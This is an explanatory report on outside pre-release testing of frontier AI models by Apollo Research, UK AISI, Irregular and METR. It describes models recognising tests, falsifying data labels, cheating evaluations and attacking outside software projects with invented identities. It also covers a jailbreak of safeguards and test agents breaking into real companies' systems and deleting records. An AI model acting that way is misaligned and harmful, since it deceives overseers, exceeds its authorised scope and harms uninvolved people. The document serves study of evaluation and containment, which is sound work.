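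In Anthropic's own measurements, Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the company acknowledged, in a passage reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. By declining, Apollo avoided publishing a low rate of deception that readers might have mistaken for clearance, but the model went on sale without a formal result from Apollo.

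Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage in GPT-5.4, comparable to those of the two models before it. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no evidence that scheming posed a substantially higher risk than in earlier models. These findings are relative, so they are reassuring only if the earlier models were safe. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen until then.

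Rates of evaluation awareness are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scenarios, the settings and how much of the model's reasoning the testers can read. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo had found evaluation awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 27.7% for GPT-5.5, at one setting for reasoning effort. It also states that Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so the 16% may come from a more limited view of the model.

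Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026, and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. In one of six scenarios, Astra worked on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

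On its face, this was a more than 200-fold drop. But Astra also voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the same setting as GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in the later GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

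### From "no deception was seen" to "the model is safe"

Developers need more than a clean test result to argue that a model is safe. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, and that limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make serious harm very difficult with monitoring in place. A scheming test like Apollo's mainly supports the first claim. Evaluation awareness undermines the second, so the developer needs separate evidence for it.

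Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 control runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. With that many runs, a standard statistical rule implies that the true rate under that prompt is very likely below 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. This is a strong result, but it does not apply to other tasks, or to the same task without the explanation, where Astra did falsify labels.

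Running more tests does not correct for a model's ability to recognise them. Suppose Alder deceives in 2% of the situations it takes for real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of Apollo's runs, Apollo sees deception in 1% of them. If a later version recognises 90% but otherwise behaves the same way, Apollo sees deception in only 0.2%. The measured rate falls to a fifth of its earlier value, while the risk to users stays the same.

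Some evidence suggests that Astra's improvement was more than this. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. On tasks where neither model had voiced any awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the difference, although unvoiced awareness still could. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, raised a different objection. Transformer quotes him as finding it discouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from high rates to about zero, because this suggested that OpenAI was patching particular faults without fixing their cause.

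### What deeper access could add

Apollo Research argues that outside testers need to see inside a model, because it may recognise a test without saying so. It cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, which examined activity inside the network and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%. The model put this awareness into words only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside testers with ordinary access cannot run either experiment.

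Apollo therefore wants developers to give outside testers the full chain of thought, permission to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and a view of the network's activity. If a developer's own staff can suppress evaluation awareness during tests, Apollo wants outside testers to be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in deeper access because it would improve its own product, but the main evidence comes from the developers, who found the effect in their own models.

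This kind of access would make a clean result more credible, but not conclusive. Suppressing an internal pattern may change behaviour for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness, and testers can only try the scenarios they have thought of. In November 2026, Apollo said six of its researchers would work inside OpenAI in a pilot project, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

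### What a weak test can still find

Evaluation awareness mainly makes good results less reliable. Deception is still worrying when the model suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that every model it tested could, when prompted, distinguish its test scenarios from real use. Its tests still found serious faults in Astra. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, Astra wrote malicious code for outside software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers, while often noting in its reasoning that the exercise might be a simulation.

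Bad results also call for caution. AISI warned that Astra might attack such targets only when it correctly judges them to be simulated, which would make the finding weaker evidence about real use. Anthropic wrote in a post on its own auditing that the weight of a bad transcript depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

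By those criteria, Apollo's findings on the early Claude Opus 4 were useful, despite the toy company names. Much of the behaviour came from the model obeying harmful system prompts, and any outside developer who builds a product on Claude can write a system prompt. Anthropic had already noticed the fault, but Apollo added independent confirmation, a comparison with other companies' models, and written advice against deployment that Anthropic then published.

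## The UK AI Security Institute: a government tester without power over release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, but it can test a model before release only if the developer lets it. The same is true of METR and Apollo Research, which are private organisations.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak established AISI in 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year. AISI had a little more than 30 researchers in May 2024. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it had "over a hundred" technical experts.

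No law entitles AISI to access a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign with both the British and the American institute. AISI has also worked with Anthropic. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026.

AISI began testing models before release around the start of 2024. That April it agreed with its new American counterpart to test models jointly and share research and access. The two institutes published a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another of OpenAI's o1 in December.

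### How a test runs

AISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and these tests need different set-ups. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, gives AISI a near-final version. To measure Alder's hacking ability, AISI needs the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, because these filters block dangerous requests or actions and, like a model's own refusals, can hide what the model can do. OpenAI gives this as the reason AISI uses its models without classifiers. To test the safeguards, AISI turns the classifiers back on and its red team looks for a way round them. If the red team succeeds, AISI tells the developer, the developer changes something, and AISI should then try again on the changed version.

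TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which summarises OpenAI's own account, lists what the company gave AISI in 2025: prototypes, internal policies, model variants with some protections lifted, and the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitoring models. The work concerned biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two sides met weekly, and AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by retraining models, changing how it enforced its policies and making some engineering fixes.

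Scores from these tests need checking by hand because models may cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it, often without any sign in the chain of thought. Making the tests realistic also carries a risk. AISI sometimes gives models live internet access so they can download tools as a human attacker would, and in July 2026 some of its test agents used that access to act against real people and organisations.

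The public learns AISI's results from its website, the developer's system card, or both, often after the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its main findings about the model's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but its results came out two weeks after the model's release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Delay can be reasonable when a finding might help attackers, but customers deciding on launch day whether to use a model may have only the developer's account.

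### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes AISI's early access to the model. AISI could compare it with earlier models because it had tracked their cyber abilities since 2023.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. But each exercise tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack requires many steps in the right order.

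AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

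In a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability at each step greatly affect how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would have to pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the arithmetic helps explain how a model can go from never finishing to finishing often within a few months.

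In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the result. The doubling is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able versions given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, are better evidence. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model, including the first version, had finished it.

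In the April test, AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's failure on Cooling Tower left open what it could do to the industrial part of the network, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part. AISI also stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), while performance was still rising, so an attacker who could pay for more might get further.

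AISI said it would move on to ranges with stronger defences. It spent five months building the next one, called "Zero Energy", which had tighter security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

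The range was easier than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than planned, though without any login details. The older GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so the range did separate it from the Astra models. But GPT-6 Astra also solved every run it completed, so AISI can rank the two Astra models only by speed and cost.

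### GPT-5.5: who decides when the tester has a concern

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a version to the public in April 2026 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests from anyone outside a programme for vetted users.

AISI tested those safeguards before the release. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a safeguard across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI was unable to verify the final version, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Shakeel Hashim made this the centre of his complaint about the whole system in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*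 (2026), writing that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

That slightly understates the evidence, since OpenAI's outside red-teamers had looked at the final version. But OpenAI had engaged them and reported their conclusion. A retest by AISI would have been more valuable. A developer can easily block the exact technique it has been shown and leave a close variant open, and the people who found the original are best placed to find the variant.

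Hashim objected to how the decision was made. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he accepted that the repaired safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI also monitored requests and could ban suspicious accounts. But OpenAI was free to release the model without waiting for a retest or following AISI's advice, and Anthropic could have done the same. AISI's measurements showed that the two companies had models of similar ability that spring. The British government had no say in OpenAI's decision to sell its model or in Anthropic's decision to hold its model back.

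### GPT-6 Astra: a bad finding and a release

AISI mainly tested what Astra would do without permission. It placed a pre-release version in simulated cyber exercises with the classifiers off, and Astra attacked outside software projects and deceived their developers, as the section on Apollo described. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, Astra used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

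Unclear instructions about which targets were allowed cannot fully explain why Astra attacked simulated internet targets. AISI checked this by telling the model more explicitly that it could attack only certain named systems inside the local environment, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet targets.

Astra also often asked for permission first, which neither earlier model ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission would be a useful safety feature if the model waited for a real answer.

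OpenAI's own results had suggested the opposite. In its launch announcement, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security company Socket, OpenAI said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of figures can be right, because a model may respect limits in the situations its developer tests and break them in others. AISI, which regards past incidents as a valuable guide to what to test, had tried different situations. The 0% applies only to OpenAI's own test, but a reader who saw only the announcement would have taken it for a general improvement. Socket points out that the announcement left out the independent findings, although OpenAI described them in the system card.

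OpenAI released Astra with its cyber safeguards on and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let the model use tools. OpenAI says its experience of running Astra internally shaped these safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether AISI's findings changed anything. The safeguards are at least relevant to those findings. AISI noted that the standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks and that isolation and monitoring may also be needed, but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

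### Voluntary access or legal powers

The voluntary arrangement let AISI start testing unreleased models within months of its creation, without waiting for Parliament. Companies have shown it things that would be hard to specify in a law in advance, such as half-finished prototypes, and have let it attack the monitors they use on their own internal systems. Some of this openness probably depends on AISI having no power to punish them. Companies would be more guarded in their weekly meetings with AISI if they expected what they said to be used as evidence. Britain is also limited in what it could compel in practice, because the leading developers are mostly American and could respond to a demanding law by launching later in Britain, or not at all.

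However, AISI cannot force a company to take part, and companies that do take part decide which version AISI gets and when. AISI can test models with openly published weights without the developer's permission, but by then anyone can have a copy, so a bad result comes too late to recall the model.

Members of Parliament took up these weaknesses in October 2026, when the Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that the developers used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

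A House of Commons select committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to access models and of any power to stop a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already on sale. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

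Keeping the regulator separate is sensible but only partly addresses the worry about trust. Developers would know that the regulator might act on whatever AISI saw, and might become more guarded anyway. The proposal also combines powers that Parliament could grant one at a time. A right to test the final version before release would have dealt with the specific problem over GPT-5.5 without requiring anyone in government to decide whether the model was safe enough. It would delay releases somewhat, perhaps by days if AISI had already tested an earlier version. A power to forbid a release is much more demanding, because someone has to set a threshold and defend it in court, using evidence from tests that models may recognise or cheat on.

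Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It argued that existing laws are patchy, no single body coordinates them, and large developers can pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. The harms it stressed include sexualised deepfakes, discriminatory profiling of prisoners and facial recognition without consent. These harms are good reasons to legislate, but testing a frontier model's hacking ability would not prevent any of them. The Committee's call therefore strengthens the case for an AI law in general more than the case for giving AISI, or a regulator beside it, power over releases.

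The government has left its options open. Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons committee's chair in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in a speech in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He also recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Britain created because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has plenty of expertise but no law to enforce.

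On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risk, according to the transcript published by Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI had just warned him in a letter, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI abilities could outpace the means to control them. AISI can evidently influence a prime minister, though it cannot delay a product. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government announced another £500 million for purposes including frontier testing and cyber defence, and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, which they are free to decline.

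## When outside tests reached real systems

When testers switch off a model's cyber classifiers to measure its hacking ability, the test environment has to keep the model away from other people's computers. Test environments repeatedly failed to do this in 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during exercises run for the developers by Irregular, a private company. Separately, two models that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

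EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv security-testing company, formerly Pattern Labs, that raised $80 million in September 2025. The leading developers shared this contractor, so a fault in its test environment could affect all of them.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact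 the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about it. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

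In the most serious incident, Irregular had unknowingly given its fictional target the name of a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in a longer account in September that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

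Simple precautions could have prevented much of this. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That would have made it easy for each side to assume the other had checked.

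Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for an independent review by METR, the company found more tests that had run with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered other organisations' systems, again during an exercise that Irregular had built. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The review was therefore useful before METR started work, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of evidence for it.

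Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it thought the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better test environments would therefore solve only part of the problem.

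### One contractor and four developers

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too. A model had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. It blamed a misconfiguration in the test environment and promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and incident reporting with outside testers.

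Meta's disclosure came a day later. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems.

After a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Google said it had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment and said the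 companies had suffered no harm. Sabin quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Google probably knew for well over a month before the public did.

Irregular published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. The company attributed the clash of names to "human oversight" and said the developers' disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, which arose in one test scenario. It did not explain Anthropic's other two incidents, which had happened in different scenarios. It also wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, although Google had not yet commented.

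Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised Irregular's post in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He pointed out that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents, and that outside readers could not check anything in the post. Irregular had given neither a total count nor dates for its corrective measures.

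The post does explain some of the pressure on testers. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, and it runs thousands of simulations across several models. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even such a low rate matters at this scale. If Irregular ran 5,000 simulations of Alder at a rate of exactly one in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident would be about 39%, rising to about 86% over four such jobs.

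Irregular also said that ordinary monitoring tools are poor at spotting such incidents because a hacking test is full of activity that looks malicious. This is a fair point about activity inside the test, but a weaker excuse for missing the internet traffic, since any outside connection from a supposedly sealed environment is a warning sign.

### AISI's tests with the internet switched on

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, with the cyber classifiers off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

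In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had set boundaries for the simulated network but not for the internet. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI acknowledges in its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to take care around real humans. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

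AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The tests began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, when data left through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have detected it sooner.

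AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. By then it had also notified GitHub, where the agents had acted, and contacted other affected parties. AISI responded faster and disclosed more than Irregular did, but it had knowingly accepted more of the risk.

### The pause and the new precautions

Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August, when it published new conditions for them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

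Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment, under close human supervision, so that the tester can find any weaknesses.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look outside its limits.
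- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is none.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model leaves the permitted scope, and ends the run.

The rule about wording addresses a fault in the Irregular tests. A model told there is no internet has reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation, whereas an instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

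Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, expanded its manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at IAPS, told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures".

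UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it published on 1 October 2026, reports that it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, and AISI then resumed most of its evaluations.

### What a sealed test loses

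Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and that a test without it may understate the danger. AISI's results support this, since Mythos 5 was not prompted to deceive anyone and a sealed network would have contained no real maintainer for it to deceive. But this does not excuse Irregular's own incidents, because Irregular says the internet access in those was unintentional.

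Testing on a replica of the internet is safer, but the results are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The result suggests progress, but Anthropic was cautious about how far it applied to the real world. AISI had the same difficulty interpreting Astra's attacks on simulated targets.

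Testers can often keep much of the realism without giving a model open internet access. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and a list of approved sites would have allowed that. The connection would also have to block uploads, because Mythos 5 caused the damage in the Irregular test by publishing a package on an ordinary software registry. For the few tests that need the live internet, someone has to decide whether the information is worth the risk to people who never agreed to take part.

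### Who sets the rules for testers

So far, developers and testers have mostly set the rules themselves. Anthropic's conditions apply to its own partners, and Anthropic helps decide whether a test of an unreleased model may use the internet. A developer needs some control over how others handle a dangerous model, but that control also lets it influence how realistic an outside test can be. OpenAI said it would work with evaluators, developers and national institutes to strengthen shared practices, and Irregular promised a white paper. An international network of government institutes had just finished its first guide to good evaluation practice. UK AISI announced the guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) on 23 July, a week before the first of these incidents became public.

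Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued the most detailed official guidance on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". The agencies recommend strict lists of permitted network connections, tested shutdown mechanisms and checks by independent auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also say senior leaders should approve the level of risk before a test starts or resumes. The practices are voluntary and do not create a body to license or inspect testers, so Irregular could ignore them and still work for any developer willing to hire it.

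The guidance also recommends telling affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public about an incident. Companies must still meet any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Otherwise the agencies ask them to share information voluntarily, including about near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for developers and neglects the organisations their models attack. This is slightly unfair, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But the guidance doesn't oblige developers to tell victims promptly, which is a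 serious gap because the victims Anthropic reached had not detected the attacks themselves.

In a letter of 2 September, US Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about when its own rules require staff to report incidents to leadership, affected parties and the government. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

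Nobody has settled who is liable. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it did so to find faults without assigning blame, which leaves open who would pay a victim. Laws against hacking often require that a person knew the access was unauthorised, so they are hard to apply when the companies learned of an attack only months later. A negligence claim looks more plausible, but a court would have to divide responsibility between a tester that left a connection open and a developer that supplied the model, removed its safeguards and did not check.

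Contracts could settle some of this in advance. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that they usually cover a particular test but not the tester's infrastructure. If Irregular discovers a fault months later, a client should be able to learn whether its tests ran on the faulty set-up. A clause giving clients that right would have helped with Anthropic's January incident, which Anthropic did not find until August. It would not protect the company whose website shared a name with a fictional target, because that company had no contract with anyone involved.

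## METR's reviews of whole companies, and its work inside Anthropic

A pre-release test usually examines one model for a few days or weeks. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR proposed a broader kind of review, in which it would periodically assess each frontier developer as a whole and ask whether the industry might soon lose control of its systems. Within a year, METR had reviewed four companies this way, and six of its staff had company laptops and office space at Anthropic.

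### Why testing the finished model is not enough

A model used inside a company can cause harm long before any pre-release test, and some models never go on sale. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff were already using the company's most capable internal model for research.

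The danger also depends on how the company uses and oversees the model. Suppose Alder's developer lets it change the company's security software without review, while a rival gives an equally capable model no such permission and has a person read its logs. The two models would score the same on a capability test, but the first company runs a much greater risk. An outsider can see this difference only by examining the companies' permissions, monitoring and incident records.

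Evaluation awareness led Apollo Research to ask for deeper access to models. It is also a reason to look at company records, because they show what a model did in thousands of ordinary tasks that nobody had designed as a test.

Apollo would also start earlier than METR, by reviewing the training itself. If training had rewarded Alder for hiding its mistakes, the training records might show this even when the finished model behaved well. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than an outsider could. But it thinks detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one evaluator could develop those skills by working across several developers. This would work only if outside reviews of training became normal practice, since one cooperative company would not provide enough experience.

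The strongest objection is that a company is much harder to examine than a model. Anyone with access to Alder can repeat a test and compare the results, but a company's reviewer sees what its staff choose to show and often needs the same staff to explain it. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well.

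Auditors also lack agreed methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned that talk of "auditing" had got ahead of the science. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. She therefore wants the evidence itself made public, so that others can argue over it and develop standards. By contrast, Apollo has suggested that a trusted outsider could examine the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion.

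These difficulties are good reasons to keep testing models and to be modest about what a company review can establish. But testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that arises before release.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first review of this kind covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR also drew on its own tests, published sources and a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic, which an Anthropic staff member had initiated separately.

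The review concerned "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For Alder, it would ask whether the model could start extra copies of itself and keep them running, whether it ever tried anything like that, and whether the company's safeguards would stop it. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them highly resistant to security and monitoring.

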